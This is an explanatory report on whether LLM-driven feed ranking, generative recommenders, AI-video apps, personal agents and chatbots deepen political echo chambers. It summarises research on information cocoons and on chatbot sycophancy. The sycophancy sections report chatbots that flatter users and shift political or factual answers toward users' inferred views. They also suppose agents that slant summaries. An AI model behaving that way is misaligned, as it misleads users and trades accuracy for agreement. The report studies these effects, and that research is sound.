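Collaborative filtering can recommend a post only after some people have reacted to it, but an LLM can estimate a new post's subject, tone and political leaning before anyone has seen it. In early 2026 Meta began running every public Reel and feed post on Instagram through an LLM, according to LongPort, an investment service that summarised Meta's July earnings call. Meta also uses AI agents to rate the quality of posts and test changes to the ranking. X's Grok-based ranker does not analyse the content of posts.

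Meta reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by more than 10 per cent in a year, and credited better ranking. That figure doesn't isolate the contribution of LLMs or measure any effect on politics. A system that can identify an argument for rent control could show Dana, the tenant from earlier examples, more of the same. It could also detect that nine of her ten posts make the same case and replace a few. Which it does depends on the goal the company chooses.

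### Writing out the next recommendation

A conventional recommender scores candidate items one by one and shows those with the highest scores. In July 2026 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that its new "Generative Recommender" no longer scores every possible advertisement individually, and called this "a paradigm shift", according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. Her description fits the general idea of generative recommendation, but it doesn't establish how closely Meta's system resembles the ones researchers have studied.

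Those systems first give every item a short code, such as 12–87–203, whose numbers run from broad to fine. The first number identifies which of, say, 256 reference points is nearest to the item's embedding (its list of numbers). The second identifies a point that approximates the remaining difference, and the third does the same for what is left after that, much as 0.738 is 0.7 plus 0.03 plus 0.008. Three numbers allow 256³, or about 16.8 million, different codes.

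The model reads the codes of everything the user has chosen before and predicts the next code one number at a time, in the way a chatbot predicts the next word:

probability of an item = P(first number) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

If the three numbers in an item's code have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the item's probability is their product, 0.06. The system then looks up which item has that code, so a generative recommender selects existing items rather than creating new ones. Similar items share the first number in their codes, so a few clicks can raise or lower the chances of a whole group of them at once. That might narrow a feed faster than scoring items separately, or it might spread recommendations across more items within the group.

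### A simulation of narrowing

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* An "information cocoon" is a feed that narrows around a person's past choices. The researchers used Amazon data on 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys, and had an LLM write a profile of each person from their real history. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender showed every simulated shopper five products, the LLM chose one for them, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices.

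They compared two conventional systems, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. To measure how varied each person's list was, they used

entropy = −Σ (share of the list in a category × natural logarithm of that share).

Five products from five categories score 1.61, a three-two split between two categories scores 0.67, and five from one category score 0. They also measured how much different people's lists overlapped by dividing the number of products two lists shared by the number of different products across both. Two lists of five with one product in common score 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. They used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the system recommended products, from 0 if it recommended all of them equally often to nearly 1 if almost all its recommendations were for the same handful.

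| After 15 rounds | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between people, office products | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Overlap between people, toys | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.057 |
| Gini coefficient, toys | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

Variety fell in most comparisons, and at first it fell fastest under the conventional systems. In one case, the finest categories of toys, OneRec's lists stayed about 50 per cent more varied than at the start. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. Their results support this fairly well for variety, but less well for the other measures. With toys, OneRec's users ended up with slightly more similar lists than users of either conventional system, and both generative systems favoured popular products more heavily. They had done so from the first round, though,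 so the feedback loop itself added less.

The generative systems also narrowed the range of broad product groups they recommended from, which lists of individual products can hide. With office products, the ten most common first numbers, which mark these groups, accounted for 27 per cent of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 86.6 per cent in the last. TIGER was sending most people to a few groups while still varying the products within them. Larger models narrowed less. With toys, the largest version of OneRec still used 129 of the 256 possible first numbers at the end, while the smallest used 63.

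If a political feed narrowed like this, the effect would depend on what the first number stood for. Codes built from article text would probably put a landlord's and a tenant's case about rent control close together, so a feed could concentrate on housing and still carry both sides. Codes built from user behaviour might separate the two, because different people click on them. The experiments covered both kinds of code, but used shopping data. Behaviour-based codes lost more variety with TIGER and office products, while some results for OneRec and toys went the other way.

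The simulated shoppers had to choose something in every round and could not search, get bored or leave. The researchers did not compare their choices with those of real shoppers, and they ran each set-up only once, so a small gap such as 0.057 against 0.050 could be due to chance. The experiment is useful for comparing systems under identical conditions, but it is poor evidence of how much a real feed would narrow and no evidence of whether anyone's opinions would change.

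### Feeds of AI-made videos

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos inside its Meta AI app, in September 2025. OpenAI followed on 30 September with the Sora app, which it announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that both recommended videos based on what a person had already engaged with. But users typed the prompts and shared the resulting videos with everyone else, so both apps ranked existing videos, as ordinary feeds do, rather than generating each clip for the person watching it.

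Vibes grew quickly at first. In October 2025, Li said that users had generated more than 20 billion images in it (Engadget, *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*). By February 2026, Meta was testing a separate Vibes app (eWeek, 2026, *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora*). That summer, Meta released Pocket, where people use AI to make small games and browse games made by others in a social feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). By 21 August, Pocket was available across the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*).

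Sora lasted less than seven months. OpenAI shut the app and website on 26 April 2026 and said outside developers would lose access on 24 September, according to its help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reported that the app had been losing popularity. It also used a great deal of computing power while AI companies were short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In October The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described talks about handing the model to a start-up, which would sell it as a tool for film-makers rather than as a social feed.

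Sora's rules show how much control the operator of such a feed has. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) explains that the company could block unwanted material before it was generated, because every post was made within Sora. It kept out extremist propaganda and videos that used living people's likenesses without consent. The document also lists a person's ChatGPT history among the signals the ranking might use, unless the person turned this off. The ranking could therefore have drawn on someone's chats about rent control, even if she had never revealed her view by clicking on a post.

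Meta's published figures don't separate political images from others, and they count the images people make, which is a poor guide to how many others see. AI-made posts also circulate in ordinary feeds. 404 Media reported that people trying to earn money filled Facebook with them, and that Facebook's recommendations spread them because they increased engagement. One man told Fortune that his TikTok and other feeds were already full of AI-made videos, including fake reports of natural disasters. These accounts show that AI-made posts can spread widely, but they don't show what share of political posts are AI-made.

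### Is supply what limits personalisation?

The main reason to expect generative AI to intensify echo chambers is that it can write new posts for each user, while a ranking system can only choose among posts that exist. If nobody has written the post that would best hold a user's attention, a ranking system has to show one that holds it less well. A generator could write that post, using the user's street, job and favourite jokes, and write a different one for their neighbour. Mark Zuckerberg predicted in January 2026 that Meta's apps would come to understand their users and "generate great personalized content", according to techyes' *Mark zuckerberg meta earnings q4 2025*.

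How much this would add depends on how many suitable posts already exist. Suppose a post's fit with Dana's taste is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of n posts then has an expected fit of

n ÷ (n + 1).

If posts' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three posts averages 0.75, and a perfect generator would add 0.25. The best of a thousand averages 0.999, so the generator would add almost nothing. Large platforms already have far more than a thousand posts that take one side in a national argument, so they don't need a generator to fill a feed with them.

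The calculation changes if a post has to suit Dana in several ways at once. If one post in ten matches her on each of six unrelated traits, such as subject, town, length and sense of humour, only one in a million matches on all six. A generator would therefore make more difference to local politics, small languages and appeals to a person's own circumstances than to the usual partisan material. A generated post would still suit Dana only if the platform guessed correctly what she wants.

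Popularity may also limit the benefit of a perfect match. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but different songs succeeded in identical settings, and quality was a poor predictor of success. A post made for one person can't build up an audience in this way. It also can't show her real agreement from other people, so a feed of private posts would lack one of the causes of group polarisation and come closer to Pariser's filter bubble.

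### Would it pay?

The argument also assumes that generation costs little. Meta's revenue from July to September 2026 was $64.6 billion, and an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That is about 19 cents per daily user per day. If a typical user watched 100 clips a day and did nothing else, each viewing would bring in about a fifth of a cent. A clip made for one viewer would have to cost less than that, but a clip with 10,000 viewers could cost up to $19. Americans are worth more to advertisers than the average user, so Meta could spend more on clips for them. The end of Sora suggests that video was still too expensive for one-viewer clips in early 2026. Text is much cheaper to generate, and political arguments often need only text.

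Even if tailored posts were cheap to produce, a platform might have little reason to make political ones. Meta wants people to spend time on its platforms, and politics was a small part of the typical Facebook feed even before the company temporarily cut political posts. An endless supply of generated posts about kittens might hold people's attention just as well and cause fewer complaints. Feeds could then contain less politics of any kind, which would leave people worse informed but not more one-sided. Meta would also face a legal risk in the United States, because Section 230 would probably not cover a false claim that its own model had composed unprompted.

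A company can end up tailoring posts politically without intending to. Lerman argues that ranking systems learn mainly from quick, emotional reactions because these are the easiest to predict, and that hostility towards opponents reliably produces them. A generator trained on the same reactions could learn to write hostile posts, even if its engineers only wanted to increase engagement.

Campaigns, advertisers and people selling outrage have a much clearer motive than the platforms. They can use AI to write a hundred versions of a message, see which ones the ranking spreads, and write more like those. People already adjust their posts to what ranking rewards, and AI lets them do it faster. This doesn't require a breakthrough in generating content for one person, so it seems the likelier way for AI to make feeds more hostile in the next few years. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta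 Disruption* divides users into 90 per cent who only consume, 9 per cent who edit or distribute, and 1 per cent who create. If that rule of thumb is roughly right, the number of creators would double if one consumer in 90 started creating with an AI tool.

### Agents that read for you

The news-reading agent that Negroponte imagined in 1995 is now close to an ordinary product. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in August 2026, and OpenAI has a rival called Dots. Veiga reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, which took a month and a half according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). The number of accounts does not show how many people use Muse regularly, or whether they ask it about the news.

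An agent could widen Dana's reading, because it can read a hundred articles about rent control where she would open five. But she would see only its summary. If 60 of the articles supported rent control and 40 opposed it, the agent could give each side two sentences, give supporters three and opponents one, or present one side's figures as fact. Most of the methods in earlier sections wouldn't detect this, because they count which articles or sources reach a person. Researchers would have to compare each summary with everything the agent had read. Dana would also find it hard to check, because a summary doesn't show what it leaves out, whereas she can scroll past the top of a feed. An agent that knows her views might also tell her what she wants to hear, a problem chatbots already have.

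### Telling the feed what to do

LLMs also let people give a ranking system instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI's Sora app offered this from the start, using what the company called "a new class of recommender algorithms". OpenAI said it regularly asked people about their wellbeing and offered to adjust their feeds. By default, the app favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire users to make their own. OpenAI said it was not trying to maximise time spent in the feed. The app closed before it was clear whether a feed run this way would keep its audience, and its other problems make it a poor test.

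Written instructions can be far more precise than a like or a slider. Dana could ask for the best arguments against rent control, from people who live in her city, without insults. She could also ask to see no posts from landlords. Such instructions give people more control, but, as Milli and colleagues' simulation suggested, they may mainly remove the other side's posts unless people ask for variety or the feed provides it by default. Many people will probably never write an instruction, just as few answer platforms' surveys.

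Outsiders can use the same technology without the platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did with their browser extension for X, and similar tools could apply any standard the user chose. But many people use phone apps, which outsiders cannot easily alter. A personal agent might get around this by reading the feed and passing on a selection. The company behind the agent would then choose what the user sees instead of the platform, although Meta would be both the platform and the agent's company for a Facebook user who relied on Muse.

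## Do chatbots reinforce their users' political views?

A feed selects from existing posts, while a chatbot writes a new answer to each question. A chatbot can confirm a user's existing beliefs in two ways. First, the user's question may assume its answer. If Dana, the tenant who supports rent control, asks "Why does rent control help tenants?", even a chatbot with no information about her will probably list the benefits. Second, the chatbot may fit its answer to the user's views. Dana might ask "Does rent control work?" and still get a favourable answer because the chatbot has stored notes from her earlier conversations, has inferred her politics from them, or tends to agree with whatever its user seems to think. Researchers call this last tendency sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

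Researchers can separate the two by having different users ask exactly the same question. If the answers then differ more than chance would explain, the wording can't be the reason.

Early research focused on how people question chatbots. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments by Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), people searched more selectively when they used LLMs to learn about politics. Sharma and colleagues called this a "generative echo chamber". People probably still ask leading questions, but the chatbots in those experiments are several generations old. Many chatbots can now keep information about a user between conversations, so recent research has looked more closely at how chatbots adapt to users.

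### Why training can reward agreement

An LLM first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give answers that people like. They typically have the model write several answers to the same prompt and ask people to rank them (Timoneda, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, 2026). A second model learns to score answers based on those rankings, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. If the people ranking answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

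Even a slight preference for agreement could matter a lot in politics. Suppose raters give an answer up to 10 points for accuracy and one extra point for agreeing with them. If a rater believes the Earth is flat, an answer that agrees gets 1 point and an accurate answer gets 10. But two answers that reach opposite conclusions about rent control might each get 7 points for accuracy, and the rater would then score the one they agree with higher. Agreement has the most influence on questions that accuracy doesn't settle, unless developers add separate rules for political subjects, as several do.

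Feedback from users after release can have the same effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company promised to rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users wanted, according to *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

### The same question from different users

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (November 2025) tested how ChatGPT uses stored information about users. They opened three new accounts and created one persona with views typical of Republican voters and one with views typical of Democratic voters. Each persona had four opinions, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, but never named a party. The researchers gave ChatGPT these opinions either through custom instructions, a text box for standing information about the user, or through conversations that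 ChatGPT saved to its memory. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored information.

Some answers differed strikingly between personas. When the researchers asked for three ways to improve America, the Republican persona with custom instructions got a list that included finishing border barriers and cutting regulations on small businesses. The Democratic one got automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy. But the answers about how climate change affects the world were very similar, and the choice of news stories showed no relation to the persona.

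The test was small, and the researchers asked most questions only once in each condition. They also measured how many words the answers shared, from 0 for none to 1 for all. When the personas were set through custom instructions, answers to the two opposite personas had an average overlap of 0.24. Answers to the same Republican persona, set through memory in one case and custom instructions in the other, had an overlap of 0.23. Shared words therefore can't distinguish political adaptation from the ordinary variation between ChatGPT answers, and the evidence is in what the answers recommended.

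ChatGPT argued against the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes over 20 messages, and saved that opinion only when the researchers told it to.

Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several LLMs for personal advice and political explanations, with and without this history. Adding a memory profile of the user made personal advice more agreeable by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

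On politics, the models' explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71 per cent of participants fairly accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 per cent. In those cases, participants' ratings of how well the explanations reflected their views rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Models that infer users' politics more accurately might therefore mirror them more, but a sample of 38 students is too small to show by how much.

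### Six chatbots and the question of abortion

Timoneda tested a wider range of systems in the summer of 2026, using 7,500 scripted conversations. In each one, an artificial user revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's opinion varied, across five groups from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Two LLMs scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The table shows how often each chatbot declined to take a position on abortion, and its lowest and highest average scores among the five groups.

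| Chatbot | Declined to take a position | Average score, lowest to highest group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to compare |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No positions |

GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and its answers to strongly liberal users supported legal abortion much more than its answers to strongly conservative ones. Even so, the strongly conservative users got a compromise on average rather than their own view. DeepSeek's positions shifted much further towards its users' views, but it took a position in only a minority of its answers. Claude's answers differed mainly in whether they took a position. They did so 35 per cent of the time for strongly conservative users and 3 per cent of the time for everyone else.

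Timoneda counted an answer as declining even if it set out both sides carefully without endorsing either. Many people who worry about echo chambers would call that a good answer. But some chatbots had already taken sides before the final question, which a test that asked only that question would have missed. DeepSeek's replies to users' last statement about abortion averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal users.

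The chatbots behaved differently on other subjects. All six adapted to the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but four gave nearly the same answer to everyone on climate change. Grok 4.3's agreement with the scientific consensus on climate averaged 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of the raters. The chatbots follow the evidence on some questions and agree with the user on trivial ones, while their answers on abortion depend largely on the rules each developer has added.

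An update can change those rules. When Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026, it adapted to both liberals and conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. With neutral answers counted as 5, the average score fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary test of political bias might have missed the change.

Other audits have also found that chatbots adapt to users' politics. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had an LLM play users with five political identities, who discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. However, the researchers told the artificial users to debate the chatbot and try to win it over, so the figure probably describes persistent arguers better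 than people with a quick question. Agência FAPESP reported that researchers in Brazil tested 21 models and found that every one changed its answers to some degree to suit the user's politics.

Adapting to users may also distort measurements of the models' own politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that six models changed their answers much more for users who said they were conservative than for users who said they were progressive. They argue that the left-leaning answers models give to standard questionnaires partly reflect who the model infers is asking. The difference could also arise because a model that already leans left has less room to move towards a progressive user's views.

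### Do agreeable chatbots make people more extreme?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test whether agreeable chatbots change their users' opinions. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version instructed to challenge them, and a third with the ordinary chatbot. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

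*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating version made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one. The experiment is therefore evidence that a chatbot can make people more extreme when instructed to flatter them, but it provides no evidence that the GPT-4o most people were using did so.

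The third experiment separated the effects of praise and information. Validating and challenging chatbots had different effects on how extreme participants' views were when they supplied facts, but not when they just agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts seem to explain most of the effect on extremity, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Sunstein's account of group polarisation, in which one-sided arguments are one cause. Participants also rated the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, so people may not notice when a chatbot favours their views.

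*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of what users had done 49 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a personal conflict. Iyer notes that in an earlier version of the research, the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Chatbots might also leave out the perspectives of users' political opponents, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

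### When a sycophantic chatbot brings people together

The best evidence against the fear that chatbots reinforce users' political views comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them more confident in their leaning.

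The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it reduced the gap between people who had started on opposite sides by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version reduced the gap by less, but did not significantly widen it compared with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

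Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. A biased answer can do this if people already know their own side's case. Suppose there are five arguments for rent control and five against, and Dana knows four of those in favour and one of those against. A chatbot picks three arguments in favour at random and two against. On average it gives her

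3 × 1/5 = 0.6 new arguments in favour, and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 new arguments against.

Most of what it said supported her, but most of what she learned did not.

That reasoning depends on the chatbot mentioning the other side, which may explain why Rathje and colleagues' validating version had the opposite effect. The topics also differed. Few people's political identity is tied to an investment decision, whereas views on guns or abortion are often part of who someone is. So Conlon and Schwardmann's finding is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't always polarise, but weaker evidence about party politics. They also cite the results of *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which 557 people had to discover a hidden rule, as a sign that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

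The two teams' findings about what users want also seem to conflict. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some agreement but dislike too much of it. If so, companies have little reason to make chatbots ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models from eight companies and found that newer ones were no more sycophantic than older ones.

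### Persuasion is not an echo

Chatbots can also weaken people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. An LLM then argued against it, responding to each person's reasons for believing it. Belief in the theories fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

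Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, found that tailoring arguments to individuals added little to their persuasive effect. This weakens the fear that a chatbot with a long memory will be uniquely able to change people's minds. The finding is less relevant to sycophancy, which involves adopting a user's conclusion rather than tailoring arguments to them.

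An echo chamber gives people views they already hold, so a chatbot that changes their minds isn't acting as one. If it moved everyone towards one position, it would bring opponents closer together. But a company, government or campaign could still use it to influence people, and could spread a falsehood as easily as correct one. The same model can reinforce people's views or change them, depending on its instructions. The LLM in the conspiracy experiment was instructed to argue, whereas there is no particular reason for a chatbot helping Dana with her rent dispute to contradict her politics.

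### What happens over months and years

The experiments on political attitudes mostly measured people minutes after a single conversation. The effect must shrink with repetition or fade between conversations, because someone whose attitude became 2.68 points more extreme with each weekly chat would reach the end of a 100-point scale within 38 weeks, wherever they started. These experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain after a year.

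The two-month follow-up on conspiracy beliefs tested whether the effects of one conversation persist, not what regular use does. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week study with a representative American sample for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but it examined close relationships. Jain and colleagues followed real use for two weeks, but they measured the chatbots' answers, not changes in the students' politics.

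To measure the long-term effect, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot with its memory on or off for a year, and survey their opinions throughout. The researchers would also need to see the conversations, which are private, whereas research on feeds could use browsing histories and public posts. Jain and colleagues report that the average conversation in WildChat, a widely used public collection, has only two or three exchanges, which is too short to show a chatbot adapting to someone over time.

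### One chatbot for everybody, or one for each side?

So many people use chatbots that even a small influence on their political views could matter. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Before the midterm elections that November, 21 per cent of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). That figure includes people who only planned to use AI, and it doesn't show how much anyone relied on the answers.

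The effect on society depends partly on whether people use similar chatbots. Suppose two groups of voters average 3 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and conversations move each group a tenth of the way towards its chatbot's position. If everyone uses a chatbot at 4, the groups end up at 3.1 and 6.7, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. If one group uses a chatbot at 2 and the other uses one at 8, they end up at 2.9 and 7.1, and the gap grows to 4.2.

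Some evidence supports the first possibility. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the Financial Times compared the most widely used chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses and found that the chatbots nudged users towards moderate views. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed towards the centre-left and Grok towards the centre-right. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used questions from a survey of American voters and placed every model on the Democratic side, with the Grok models the most conservative on average. The two tests place Grok differently, but both put most of the leading models fairly close together.

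Convergence of this kind could reduce polarisation, but it would also give a few companies great influence and spread the same mistakes widely. And people who use the same chatbot don't necessarily get the same message. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion differed by more than 3.5 points between strong liberals and strong conservatives.

The second possibility requires people to choose chatbots by their politics. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Heseltine and colleagues that provides some evidence of this. After seeing answers from four AI systems, 1,884 Americans chose one to help with a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage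 points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one, and 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. Outside an experiment, people also choose by price, habit and what their employer provides, so the gap among actual customers could be smaller. It could also be larger if chatbots became known as belonging to one side.

Some companies might deliberately sell chatbots with different political views. Andrew Hall, a political economist quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, sees an advantage in this because no company would then dictate values to everyone. But he also asks whether it would be good for people to pick an AI that shares their values and then hear only what they already think.

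### How users could push chatbots apart

In September 2026, Törnberg and colleagues proposed that chatbots could separate politically even if no company intended it. They argue that people with different politics choose different chatbots, each company trains its chatbot on its own users' feedback, and the resulting differences affect which chatbot people choose next. The experiment on choices supports the first of these claims.

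They tested the second by training two copies of the same LLM on different feedback. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, 50 simulated users preferred the answer most popular with their party and rejected the least popular. One copy learned from users who were 90 per cent Democrats and the other from users who were 90 per cent Republicans. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly, and repeated the procedure five times with each of three models.

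| Model | New questions answered differently by the two copies |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy trained mainly on Democrats gave the more Democratic answers on average. The two Qwen copies also diverged on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training, such as economic policy, although this happened less consistently with the other models.

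Some of the disagreement may be random, because the researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same feedback for comparison in this test. A smaller experiment with a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen gives a rough idea of how much. Copies disagreed on 31.9 per cent of questions after learning from separate audiences, and on 3.8 per cent after learning from the same mixed population. Gentler training also reduced disagreement, to fewer than 4 per cent of questions for the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral.

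The feedback was also far more one-sided than the experiment on choices suggests. If two chatbots shared the market equally, a partisan gap of 20 points would give each an audience split about 60 to 40, not 90 to 10. The test shows that political feedback can make models diverge, but not that companies' current training does so.

### A simulation of the spiral

To see what would happen over time, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots, all with political positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The chatbots began close to the centre. Each round has three steps:

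1. Every user picks a chatbot, and is more likely to pick one close to their own position.
2. Each chatbot receives feedback that reflects its users' politics.
3. The chatbot moves slightly towards its users' average, while a second adjustment pulls it back towards the centre.

In the main simulations, the last step follows the formula

new position = old position + 0.05 × (users' average − old position) − 0.01 × old position.

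A version with only two chatbots shows how the process works. Suppose they start at −0.1 and 0.1, and half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4. For any user, one chatbot is 0.2 closer than the other, and

probability of choosing the closer chatbot = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sensitivity × 0.2)).

Sensitivity measures how strongly political distance affects people's choices. At 4, the value in the main simulations, 69 per cent of left-wing users choose the left-wing chatbot. The average position of its users is then about −0.15, so the chatbot moves from −0.1 to about −0.102. This makes it slightly more attractive to the left and less attractive to the right in the next round, and the two chatbots eventually settle near −0.26 and 0.26. At a sensitivity of 2, users mix more and the chatbots drift back together towards the centre. In this small version, the tipping point is a sensitivity of 3.

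The experiment on choices can't show which side of such a tipping point people are on, because nobody asked participants how much closer to them one chatbot seemed than the other. The 19.9-point gap implies a sensitivity of about 4 if that perceived difference was 0.1, but about 2 if it was 0.2. Törnberg and colleagues' full simulation has the same uncertainty, and they don't predict that chatbots will separate. They also haven't shown the third link in the argument, that users would notice the differences the training produced and switch because of them.

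The simulation also assumes that users' opinions never change, that politics has only one dimension, and that no chatbot is better or cheaper than another. Quality may matter more than politics to most people, which would keep audiences mixed. But in the simulation, a habit of returning to the same chatbot made separation more likely. The assumption about training may be the most important, because AI companies disclose little about how they use feedback. When Törnberg and colleagues gave all the chatbots the same pooled feedback, the spiral largely disappeared, even though users still chose chatbots based on politics. To do this in practice, rival companies would have to coordinate, and someone would have to decide whose feedback to include.

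A company could also keep customers from both parties by giving each party different answers. In another test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 per cent of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4 per cent. Such a chatbot would give people less reason to switch to a partisan rival. But a survey of who uses which chatbot would not detect this separation, because both parties would be using the same product and only the user and the company can see each conversation.
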